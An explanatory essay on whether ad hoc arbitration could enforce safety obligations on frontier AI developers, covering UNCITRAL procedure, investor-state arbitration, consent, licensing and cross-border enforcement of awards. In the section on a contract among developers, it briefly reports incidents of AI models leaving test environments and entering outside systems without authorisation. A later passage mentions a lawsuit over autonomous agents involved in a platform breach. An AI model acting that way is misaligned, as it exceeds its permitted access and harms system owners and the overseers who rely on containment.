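# Is ad hoc arbitration fit for enforcing safety obligations on frontier AI developers?

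## How ad hoc arbitration works, and why investor-state cases are the main evidence

In arbitration, the parties to a legal dispute agree to have one or more private individuals (the arbitrators) decide it outside the courts, and to be bound by the decision (the award). Businesses use it mostly for cross-border disputes, where neither side wants to litigate in the other's home courts. In ad hoc arbitration, the parties set up a tribunal for a single dispute, without a permanent institution to run the case, and the tribunal dissolves once it has ruled.

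Lawyers developed ad hoc arbitration for disputes that mainly concern the parties themselves. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and a breach of their safety duties would mainly harm other people. The question is whether ad hoc arbitration could also enforce those duties.

These companies have already made safety promises, many of them conditional. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will apply stated safeguards or hold the model back. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed safety frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar, according to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger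 internal controls, which left the United States with a self-regulatory system (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A voluntary pledge gives nobody a contract to sue on. Arbitration could in principle fill that gap, because arbitrators can rule on most duties that a company agrees in writing to put before them.

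### The stages of a case

Many ad hoc cases follow the rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which adopted them in 1976 and has revised them several times. Parties have used them for disputes between companies, between states, and between investors and states. The 2013 version sets out the whole procedure in 43 articles (UNCITRAL, 2013).

One of the largest cases under these rules concerned Yukos, a Russian oil company. Its former shareholders claimed that the Russian government had deliberately bankrupted it, and they have long argued that the aim was to silence its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of President Putin, as AP (2025) reported. Three shareholder companies, two from Cyprus and one from the Isle of Man, began arbitrations against Russia in 2005 under the 1976 version of the rules, which has much the same stages.

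Arbitration requires an agreement to arbitrate. In a commercial contract this is usually a clause of a sentence or two, and UNCITRAL offers a model that covers any dispute "arising out of or relating to this contract". The Yukos shareholders had no such contract with Russia, so they relied on the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, in which governments offered arbitration to foreign energy investors. Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the two sides disputed for years whether it had agreed to arbitrate.

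The claimant starts the case by sending the respondent a notice of arbitration, which identifies the agreement, describes the claim and states the remedy the claimant wants. Proceedings begin on the day the respondent receives the notice, and no official has to accept the case first. The respondent then has 30 days to answer, but the tribunal can be formed even if it does not.

Unless the parties agree on another number, the tribunal has three members. Each side appoints one, and those two choose the presiding arbitrator, who chairs. A respondent who hopes to stall might appoint nobody. After 30 days the claimant can then turn to an appointing authority, a person or body that names arbitrators when the parties fail to. If the parties have not agreed on an appointing authority either, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration designates one. (Despite its name the Permanent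 Court of Arbitration is not a court. It is an intergovernmental body in The Hague that provides support to arbitrations.)

The same fallback applies if the two party-appointed arbitrators cannot agree on a chair within 30 days. The appointing authority normally sends both sides an identical list of at least three names, and each side has 15 days to strike out the names it objects to and rank the rest. When the Secretary-General acts as appointing authority, they may choose anyone suitable, not only someone from a fixed panel, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules*. A party that refuses to take part therefore loses its say in choosing the arbitrators, and the case goes on without it.

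Arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their independence or impartiality. A party with such doubts has 15 days from learning the reason for them to challenge the arbitrator. If the other side disagrees and the arbitrator will not step down, the appointing authority decides the challenge. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos* (2014) records that the final Yukos tribunal consisted of Yves Fortier of Canada as chair, Charles Poncet of Switzerland and the American judge Stephen Schwebel, and that by agreement they heard all the shareholders' cases together.

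The parties then exchange written statements, documents and witness evidence, and either side can ask for a hearing. The tribunal can order a party to produce documents, and it can appoint its own independent expert, to whom the parties must give any relevant information the expert requests. These powers would matter a great deal in a dispute over AI test results, since the developer would hold nearly all the records. But if a party ignores an order to produce documents, the tribunal may decide on the evidence it has, and each side must still prove the facts it relies on. A claimant who needs the missing test logs could therefore lose. The UNCITRAL rules neither require nor forbid the arbitrators to infer that the logs would have hurt the developer's case.

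A majority of the tribunal can make an award. The arbitrators must give reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The losing side in principle pays the costs, though the tribunal can divide them. On 18 July 2014 the Yukos tribunal awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

An award binds the parties, but the loser can usually ask a court at the seat, the country whose law governs the arbitration, to set it aside. The choice of seat normally determines whether a party can do this and on what grounds (UNCITRAL, *Notes on Organizing Arbitral Proceedings*, 2024). Those grounds tend to concern the tribunal's authority and the fairness of the process, and courts do not normally rehear the dispute. In Yukos, the seat was the Netherlands. A Dutch court first set the awards aside for lack of a valid arbitration agreement. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020, and the Supreme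 Court upheld the substance of that ruling in 2021 but referred a narrow issue to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rejected Russia's remaining claim in February 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post. That issue was an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Supreme Court dismissed the last appeal on 17 October 2025 (OSK, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, 2025).

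The arbitration took nine years and the litigation at the seat another eleven. Collecting the award is a separate matter, which depends largely on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing awards abroad. In March 2026 the shareholders were still in the English courts, where the High Court gave them judgment for the full sum with interest in *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026).

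### Institutions, courts and regulators

In institutional arbitration, a permanent body supplies the rules and administers the case. Its staff may handle correspondence, set the deposits that cover the arbitrators' fees, and hold the money. In an ad hoc case, the parties and the tribunal must do all this themselves, including booking a hearing room and opening a bank account. In both kinds of arbitration, the parties, or someone acting in their place, choose arbitrators for that case, and those arbitrators decide the dispute.

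In practice, the line between ad hoc and institutional arbitration is blurred. When UNCITRAL's working group revised the *Notes*, it stressed that the choice "was not binary", according to Wolters Kluwer's *UNCITRAL’s 2016 Notes on Organizing Arbitral Proceedings*. For example, the Yukos case ran under UNCITRAL's ad hoc rules, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration served as its registry, in effect the clerk's office (*Yukos Universal Limited (Isle of Man) v. The Russian Federation*, Permanent Court of Arbitration).

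Ad hoc arbitration differs much more from courts than from institutional arbitration. A state appoints and pays its judges before any dispute arises, and a court can summon a defendant who never agreed to appear, whereas a tribunal has power only over those who consented. Under UNCITRAL's rules, a tribunal cannot add a third person to the case unless that person is a party to the arbitration agreement.

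Unlike a court or tribunal, a regulator can act without a claimant. It can write rules, demand information, inspect premises and open an investigation because its own staff noticed something. An ad hoc tribunal does not exist until somebody files a notice, and it has no staff to watch a company between disputes. A breach of a safety promise therefore reaches arbitration only if an outsider finds out about it, has a legal right to bring a claim and is willing to pay for the case.

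### Investor-state arbitration

Most arbitration between companies is confidential by default, so nobody can say with much confidence how well it works. Investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues the government of the country where it has invested, is far easier to study. For *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, Langford, Behn and Lie assembled a database of 1,039 proceedings and the 3,910 people known to have worked on them. They wanted to include commercial arbitrations too, but confidentiality prevented it.

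These cases are also a useful guide to AI safety because they involve both private and public interests. According to *The Legitimacy Crisis and the Empirical Turn*, the typical tribunal weighs the potential losses of a company from a rich country against the public interests of a poorer country's government. For example, a mining company may challenge the loss of a permit, or an energy company may challenge a change in subsidies. Three people chosen partly by the parties then judge a decision that affects a whole population, which few other private tribunals do regularly.

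The investor's rights come mainly from treaties, and governments have signed more than 3,500 of them. As Langford and his co-authors summarise them, a government typically promises not to expropriate an investment without adequate compensation, to give it "fair and equitable treatment" and full protection and security, and to treat the investor no worse than local investors or those from other countries. Most of the treaties also contain an offer to arbitrate, which any qualifying investor can accept by filing a claim.

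Investment agreements rarely impose obligations on the investor. Governments have lately added clauses on the environment, labour standards and corruption, but most of these bind only governments. *World Investment Report 2026*, from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, finds that only about 9 percent of the agreements signed since 2011 address such a clause directly to the investor. The system therefore offers very little experience with enforcing promises against companies, though it offers plenty with companies enforcing them against governments.

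UNCTAD knew of 1,463 treaty-based cases at the end of 2025, including 56 filed that year. The true figure is probably higher because, as UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) points out, the parties can keep some arbitrations entirely secret. Investors have sued 137 countries and the European Union. About three-quarters of the claims came from investors based in Europe or North America, and about 80 percent of the 2025 cases were against developing countries. Of the cases that have ended, states won 38 percent, investors won compensation in 29 percent, and the parties settled 17 percent. Most of the rest stopped without a decision. Treaty cases have taken 3.74 years on average from registration to final award, so Yukos was unusually slow.

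Most of these cases are not ad hoc in the strict sense. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution, had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). That total includes some disputes over contracts and national laws that UNCTAD leaves out. But like an ad hoc tribunal, an ICSID tribunal forms for one dispute and dissolves after it, and the parties normally choose its members. Evidence about how ICSID tribunals behave is therefore relevant to ad hoc arbitration. Evidence about how smoothly their cases run is less relevant, because an ad hoc tribunal would have to manage without an institution's administrative help.

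### The deployment case

An invented example makes the comparison with AI concrete. A frontier developer has its headquarters in Country A. In its published safety framework, it promises not to release any model that can carry out, without human help, more than 10 of a fixed set of 50 simulated attacks on power and water systems. On 1 March 2027 an outside testing firm reports that the developer's new model completed 17 of the 50. The developer objects that the testers gave the model tools that ordinary users would not have. On 15 March it releases the model in Country A and Country B. Customers use the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers, so the developer could still withdraw it. Nobody has yet used it in a real attack. The people at risk live in both countries, and the developer made its promise to the public at large rather than to anyone in particular.

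If a dispute over safety obligations went to arbitration, the developer would be the respondent. In investor-state cases, the company brings the claim against the government, so the public interest is on the respondent's side instead of the claimant's. This affects what we can conclude from those cases about enforcing safety obligations.

Some of the investor-state record applies directly to disputes over AI safety obligations, because it depends on how the tribunal is set up and not much on who is suing whom. This includes how the parties choose and pay arbitrators, how often the same people reappear, how much outsiders can learn, and whether separate tribunals reach compatible rulings.

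Other findings from investor-state arbitration apply differently to AI safety. Critics complain that the threat of a claim makes governments hesitate before they regulate, but a safety tribunal should make a developer hesitate before releasing a dangerous model. Some critics also believe that arbitrators lean towards claimants, which would help whoever was enforcing the safety promise. The need for consent and the burden of proof shield a government's policies from investors, but in the deployment case they would shield the developer.

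Some of the investor-state record is not relevant to AI developers. The share of cases that states win reflects the wording of investment treaties and the claims investors choose to bring, so it cannot be used to predict how often a developer would lose. Winning investors also have trouble collecting from states that claim sovereign immunity, but that problem would not arise with a private company, which has no such immunity.

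Country B might also respond to the release by banning the model. If a treaty between the two countries protected the developer's investments in Country B, the company could try to bring an investor-state claim against the ban. The record of investor-state cases would then apply directly, since the company would be suing and the government defending.

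## Consent: who could bring a safety claim against a developer

In the deployment case, the people with the most to lose live near the power and water systems that the new model can attack. Hardly any of them have a contract with the developer. A tribunal has power only over those who agreed to arbitrate, and the developer never agreed to arbitrate with these residents. On the usual view, they therefore cannot bring a claim before the tribunal, even if the developer clearly broke its promise.

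That argument holds by default, but it has exceptions. Courts sometimes apply an arbitration agreement to someone who never signed it, and a contract can give rights to outsiders. Also, even when everyone consents, some countries bar arbitrators from deciding certain disputes.

### Non-signatories and third-party rights

In *Thomson-CSF v. American Arbitration Association* (1995), a US appeals court listed five grounds for holding an outsider to an arbitration clause. The outsider's own contract may incorporate the clause by reference, or the outsider may have behaved as though the clause applied. An agent may have signed on the outsider's behalf. One company may control another so completely that the court treats the two as one. Under estoppel, an outsider who claims the benefits of a contract cannot reject its arbitration clause. Arbitrators in Paris went somewhat further in *Dow Chemical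 v. Isover Saint Gobain* (1982). They let Dow's American parent company and a French affiliate claim under clauses that only other Dow companies had signed, because both had played a part in the contracts.

All these grounds depend on some link to the contract. They might bring in the developer's subsidiary in Country B, or a firm that later bought its business, but a family living beside a substation has no such link. Companies also use these doctrines defensively. In *GE Energy v. Outokumpu* (2020), the owner of an Alabama steel plant sued over failed motors, and the supplier tried to move the case to arbitration under a contract it had not signed. The US Supreme Court held that the New York Convention does not bar that argument.

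A contract can get round the problem by stating which outsiders may enforce it. English law makes this fairly easy. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the parties can give an enforceable right to people they identify by name, class or description, and if an arbitration clause covers that right, the outsider can arbitrate. A developer could therefore promise, in a contract under English law, that any resident of a country where its model is on sale may bring a claim. But the Act also lets the parties reserve a power to cancel the outsiders' right without asking them, so the right would be secure only if the drafters left that power out.

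American courts have been reluctant to let outsiders enforce a contract that does not say whether they can. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city that it would supply the fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down for lack of water, and New York's highest court held that the owner could not sue on the city's contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal government to cap what they charged certain clinics. The Supreme Court held that the clinics could not sue under those agreements for overcharging, although the caps existed for their benefit. If Country A had a safety contract with the developer that did not mention the residents, an American court would probably not let them sue under it either.

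Arbitration does have one advantage for outsiders here, because the parties can agree to let them claim before anyone is harmed. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not entitle people to damages in federal court. An arbitration agreement could allow a named outsider to claim as soon as the developer releases a model that has crossed the threshold.

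### Which disputes arbitrators may decide

Arbitrability is the question of whether the law allows a subject to be settled by arbitration. Under the New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an award if its own country's law reserves the subject for the courts. Criminal guilt is the obvious example. Countries vary on other subjects, and many are permissive. Swiss law, for instance, allows international arbitrators to decide any claim that involves an economic interest.

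In the leading American case, *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985), the Supreme Court let arbitrators in Japan decide a car dealer's claims under US antitrust law, which, like safety law, exists to protect the public. The Court reasoned in part that American courts could check, when someone tried to enforce the award, whether the tribunal had dealt with those claims.

By the same logic, arbitrators could probably decide whether a developer had broken a contractual safety promise, and perhaps whether it had broken a safety statute, to the extent the dispute between the two parties required it. They could not convict the developer or fine it on the state's behalf. For the deployment case, arbitrability is a much smaller obstacle than consent.

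### Whether developers' existing promises are binding

The search for consent in developers' existing promises would start with the two-page White House accord that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should check them again, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

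The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no tribunal or other means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests the parties did not intend to be legally bound, as a contract normally requires. The text also leaves open turning the measures into law later, which would be odd if the signatories thought they were already enforceable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

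The December follow-up is more precise. According to Stan, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. An arbitrator could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by the deadline, but the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Without a claimant or a forum, the deadlines have little legal force.

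The auditors, at least, will have contracts with the developer, and these might well contain an arbitration clause. The clause would cover disputes between the two firms, perhaps over fees or access to records. Residents of Country B could not use it unless the firms had chosen to let them.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are even further from being a contract. They came out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September and confidential talks afterwards. The organiser, a British foundation called the Ditchley Foundation, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone, but Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina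 Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says they do not, because they carry no penalties and no body checks compliance.

The ten principles are also worded too vaguely for a tribunal to apply. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". An arbitrator could not tell from this whether a developer may release a model that completed 17 of 50 simulated attacks. Some of the guidance under the headings is more concrete. For example, Thesis9 reports guidance that anyone facing a high-stakes decision in health, justice, education or security should have a human to appeal to if AI played a part in it. That could be the basis of a real duty if it were put in a contract.

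Safety frameworks often contain thresholds that an arbitrator could apply, but the developer writes the framework alone and can rewrite it. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by the end of 2025 names a tribunal.

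A promise to the public can occasionally become a contract. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a firm advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its remedy and still caught influenza. The English Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because the advertisement said the firm had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. A customer in the deployment case might argue that she subscribed because of the developer's safety promise. She would have to show that the promise was an offer rather than a description of policy, and consumer terms usually state that they are the entire agreement. Her neighbour, who has never used the model, has done nothing that could count as accepting an offer. Even if either had a contract with the developer, the framework contains no arbitration clause, so they would have to go to court.

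Legislators can make a developer's safety framework enforceable without an arbitration agreement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, although only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

### The arbitration clauses that users accept

Some developers have agreed to arbitrate with millions of their own users. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers require users to bring disputes before a private provider, National Arbitration and Mediation, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Users give up jury trials and class actions. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims, the provider handles them in batches of up to 50. By contrast, Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general terms in 2025 sent disputes to courts in California.

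These clauses give a harmed user only a limited forum. The same OpenAI terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. Courts do not always enforce such caps, particularly for physical injury, but few lawyers would take an individual case under one, and the class action that might have made it worthwhile is unavailable. The clause is also meant for the user's own disputes with the company, so a subscriber who had lost nothing would struggle to use it to enforce a safety promise meant to protect a city's water supply.

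Companies sometimes try to apply arbitration clauses in consumer contracts to people and events that have little to do with the original purchase. In 2024 a widower sued Disney after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a restaurant meal. Disney argued that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. A developer could make a similar argument against a victim who had a chatbot account.

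US law puts some limits on what an arbitration clause can block. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer, because the agency was not a party to it. Consumer terms should therefore not stop a regulator from suing a developer. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's highest court refused to enforce a clause that took away a customer's right to seek, in any forum, an order protecting the general public. Congress can go further, as it did in 2022 when it let people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court despite an arbitration clause they had accepted earlier.

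People who have not accepted a developer's terms can sue in public court. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's autonomous agents. According to Duball, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI violated a computer-access statute and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A resident of Country B who had never accepted a developer's terms might therefore find it easier to reach a public court than one of the developer's customers would.

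### A contract among developers

The existing promises do not create the consent that a safety claim would need. The developers could create it themselves by signing a contract in which each accepts the same release threshold and agrees to arbitrate alleged breaches.

In the deployment case, the claimant would then be a rival company. Rivals are well qualified to bring a claim because they understand the test results, can pay for lawyers, and lose customers when a competitor releases a model that they themselves would have had to hold back. The UNCITRAL rules would work without modification because every party to the dispute would have signed the arbitration agreement.

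Every signatory that could bring a claim could also face one. Three of the six companies behind the White House accord had recently disclosed incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. A company that brought a claim over an incident like these could expect one in return. If both sides preferred silence, no claim would be brought. If a rival did file a claim, it could drop it in exchange for something unrelated to safety, such as a cheap licence for computer chips.

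The contract could reduce this risk by giving a signatory that does not build models the right to bring a claim. The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety gave trade unions this right against clothing brands. An insurer or a civil-society group might fill the role here, but the developers would have to invite it in, knowing that it could bring claims against them.

A contract among rivals not to release certain products also raises an antitrust question, because it limits what customers can buy, and competition authorities generally object to that. A safety motive may not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that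 competition is harmful.

This has led to a debate about whether developers need an antitrust waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than that debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For instance, American companies can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Joint research ventures and standards bodies that notify the authorities can also limit their liability to ordinary rather than triple damages. An agreement to run common tests or hire auditors would be easier to defend than one to hold back a model.

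The issue would probably come up in the arbitration. A developer accused of breaking its promise could reply that the promise was an illegal restraint on competition and therefore void. The tribunal could rule on that defence, but its ruling would not be final. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must set aside an award that conflicts with the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, if their own rules let them set awards aside on grounds of public policy. The signatories would want a competition authority's opinion before relying on a contract like this.

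### A contract with a government

A government could instead sign a safety contract with each developer and bring claims itself. Country A could then claim as soon as the developer released the model on 15 March. Country B could claim only if it had its own contract, which a small country may lack the bargaining power to get. Without one, Country B's residents, like the warehouse owner in *Moch*, could not claim under Country A's contract unless Country A had negotiated rights for them.

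In the United States, a federal agency also cannot agree to binding arbitration until its head, in consultation with the Attorney General, has issued guidance on when to use it. Disputes over government purchases normally go to specialised boards or to the Court of Federal Claims.

The larger worry is that the government might not want to bring a claim. It may be a customer of the developer, or regard the company as a national asset in a race with other countries. Trump told reporters after the September accord that AI companies should police themselves, which suggests his administration may be reluctant to bring claims. If neither side wanted to disclose a breach, the public might never learn of it, because only the government and the developer would hold the contract and the test results.

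American practice in 2026 already had some of these features. In June an executive order instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised the framework's secrecy, and smaller developers were also unhappy about it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Secrecy matters here because outsiders cannot easily accuse a company of breaking rules they have never seen.

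### A treaty

A treaty would let Country B bring a claim, but normally against Country A, not the developer. In the classic example, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The United States took up the farmers' cause, Canada agreed in a 1935 treaty to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal imposed controls on the smelter's emissions. The smelter's owner was not a party to the case, and Canada was responsible for making it comply.

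In the deployment case, Country B would argue that Country A had failed to stop a release it had promised to prevent. This kind of claim suits a harm that crosses borders, and Country B's residents would not need any relationship with the developer. They could not proceed without their government, however, and it would weigh the claim against everything else it wants from Country A, which may include military protection or continued access to the model.

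States could also send such disputes to a political body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would send them to its Executive Council. To give individuals a claim against the developer itself, a treaty would have to require each government to obtain its developers' consent, most naturally as a condition of licensing them.

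### A licence

A state can license a developer to sell its model on the condition that the developer accepts arbitration with claimants the state chooses. Country B might name its residents, its water and power companies, a consumer organisation or the governments of neighbouring countries. By accepting the licence, the developer makes them all a standing offer to arbitrate, which each can accept by filing a claim.

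Investor-state arbitration also rests on a standing offer to arbitrate, which a government makes to foreign investors. In 1995 the lawyer Jan Paulsson called this "arbitration without privity", meaning arbitration between parties that have no contract with each other. Under a licence, the company would instead make the offer and the public would accept it. The European Commission has done something similar in competition law, approving some mergers on condition that the merged company arbitrate with rivals who complain that it has broken its commitments.

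If many people could bring a claim, a developer would find it much harder to keep them all quiet, because it could settle with one resident and still face the next. Claimants could also proceed when the regulator was reluctant to act. This is the main reason to include arbitration, since a regulator able to grant a licence could simply withdraw it. They would still need to learn of the test result and find the money for a case, so a serious version of this design would have to require the results to be published and some of the costs to be covered.

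A developer might object that it had consented under pressure. The European Court of Human Rights considered this kind of objection in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). It decided that arbitration was in effect compulsory for the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, because she could compete professionally only if she accepted it. The arbitration was still lawful, but she was entitled to the guarantees of a fair trial, including a public hearing. If the same reasoning applied to a licensed developer, the tribunal would have to behave more like a court, which would probably benefit the public as well.

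A licence also requires a government willing to create one. The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill from December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observes that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government could attach an arbitration condition to such an approval, but the condition would reach only developers that need the approval. If Country B had no licensing system, its residents would depend on Country A to name foreigners among the claimants.

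### Proposals for arbitrating AI disputes

Published proposals for settling cross-border AI disputes give little detail on these questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, scores countries on their arrangements for governing AI. One of its criteria is whether "a mechanism accepts AI-related cross-border disputes or complaints". This criterion is listed alongside joint investigations, rulings against foreign providers and reviews of cross-border services. A country could apparently meet it with a complaints desk at a regulator, and the criterion does not specify who may complain, against whom, or with what result.

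*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, proposes a United Nations platform with some authority over implementation and oversight. International conventions would gradually place duties on member states. For cross-border violations, the report recommends standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. In an emergency, countries might coordinate to halt a model's deployment. These are forms of cooperation between governments, so a resident of Country B would again have to rely on officials.

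*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) comes closer to the residents' problem. It starts from the premise that debates about AI liability remain mostly confined to national systems, while the harms can cross borders. It draws on principles from other fields, including strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and collective compensation funds. A legislature can impose both without the developer's agreement to arbitrate. According to the paper, though, rivalry between states would make either hard to set up internationally.

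The most detailed rules come from JAMS, an American arbitration company, which published rules for disputes about AI systems in 2024. Under these rules, experts inspect the system in a secure environment that its owner provides, which would help protect the owner's secrets in the deployment case. But the rules apply only where the parties have chosen them, so the residents of Country B would still have no agreement to rely on.

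## What a tribunal can order, how fast, and where the award can be enforced

Suppose Country B solves the consent problem by writing arbitration into the developer's licence, and a group of its residents wins a claim. The developer keeps its headquarters, its servers and most of its money in Country A, so the residents need a court there to enforce the award. Courts usually enforce foreign arbitral awards but often refuse to enforce another government's fines, which is the best argument for using arbitration to enforce safety duties.

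### How the New York Convention works

The New York Convention has 172 parties, including the United States, China, Britain and France, according to *Contracting States*. It covers awards by arbitrators appointed for a single case as well as those from permanent institutions (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 2019). The winner gives a court the award and the arbitration agreement, with translations if necessary. The court must then enforce the award under its ordinary procedures and cannot impose substantially heavier conditions or fees than it does for domestic awards.

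The court can refuse enforcement on only seven grounds, and the loser has to prove the first five: the arbitration agreement was invalid; the loser had no proper notice or no chance to present its case; the award went beyond what the parties had submitted; the tribunal or its procedure departed from the parties' agreement; and the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it. The court may also refuse on its own initiative if its law reserves the subject for the courts or if enforcement would violate public policy. An ordinary mistake by the arbitrators is not a ground for refusal.

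Courts read the public policy ground for refusing enforcement narrowly. According to the handbook for judges by ICCA (2024), an international association of arbitration specialists, American courts refuse only where enforcement would offend the country's most basic notions of morality and justice, and Hong Kong's courts look for an injustice that shocks the conscience. But a court in Texas did reject an $18 billion award made in Egypt because the arbitration had ignored the agreed procedure, and several of the arbitrators were criminally convicted as a result.

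A developer that had accepted the licence and taken part in the case would struggle to use most of these grounds. If Country A were the United States, the developer might argue that an order to switch off a model restricts speech. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. But unlike that defendant, who had never agreed to limit what he wrote, the developer would have promised in writing to hold the model back.

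About a third of the parties, including the United States and China, apply the Convention only to disputes that their own law treats as commercial. A developer might argue that a safety duty owed to the public is regulatory, not commercial. *Island Territory of Curaçao v. Solitron Devices* (1973) suggests that American courts would not readily agree. Solitron, an American electronics company, had promised the government of Curaçao to set up factories there and employ local people. The government won an arbitration over the broken promise, and American courts enforced the award. But the trial judge speculated that the commercial limit might exclude "political awards", which would give a developer some support for this argument.

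American law also leaves out awards solely between US citizens, unless their relationship has a reasonable connection with another country. A safety contract among American developers would probably pass this test if it covered releases abroad. If it failed, the winner could still enforce the award under federal law on domestic awards.

### Why fines are harder to collect abroad

Under an old common-law rule, the courts of one country do not enforce the penal laws of another. Legal 500's guide to American practice cites *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) for this rule. The Supreme Court there treated a law as penal if it punishes a wrong to the public rather than compensates the person harmed. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains that the uniform statutes most American states have adopted for foreign money judgments also exclude fines and penalties.

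Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, ran into this problem in 2026. In March it fined the American message board 4chan £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. 4chan, which says it has no presence outside the United States, did not pay. It had also sued Ofcom in Washington, but in September a judge dismissed the suit because Ofcom has sovereign immunity, Curcio (2026) reported in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

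The judge remarked that American courts are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments, as 4chan's lawyer notes in Byrne (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The remark was not a ruling, but Ofcom has had trouble collecting its fines more generally. In October its chief executive told MPs that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act, according to a report reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Four of the fined sites had blocked British users, and three had changed nothing.

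A frontier developer is a less extreme case than 4chan. It probably has offices and paying customers in the countries that might fine it, and it would usually pay a fine to keep them. A country like Country B would have difficulty collecting if the developer has few assets there to seize and is willing to lose the market.

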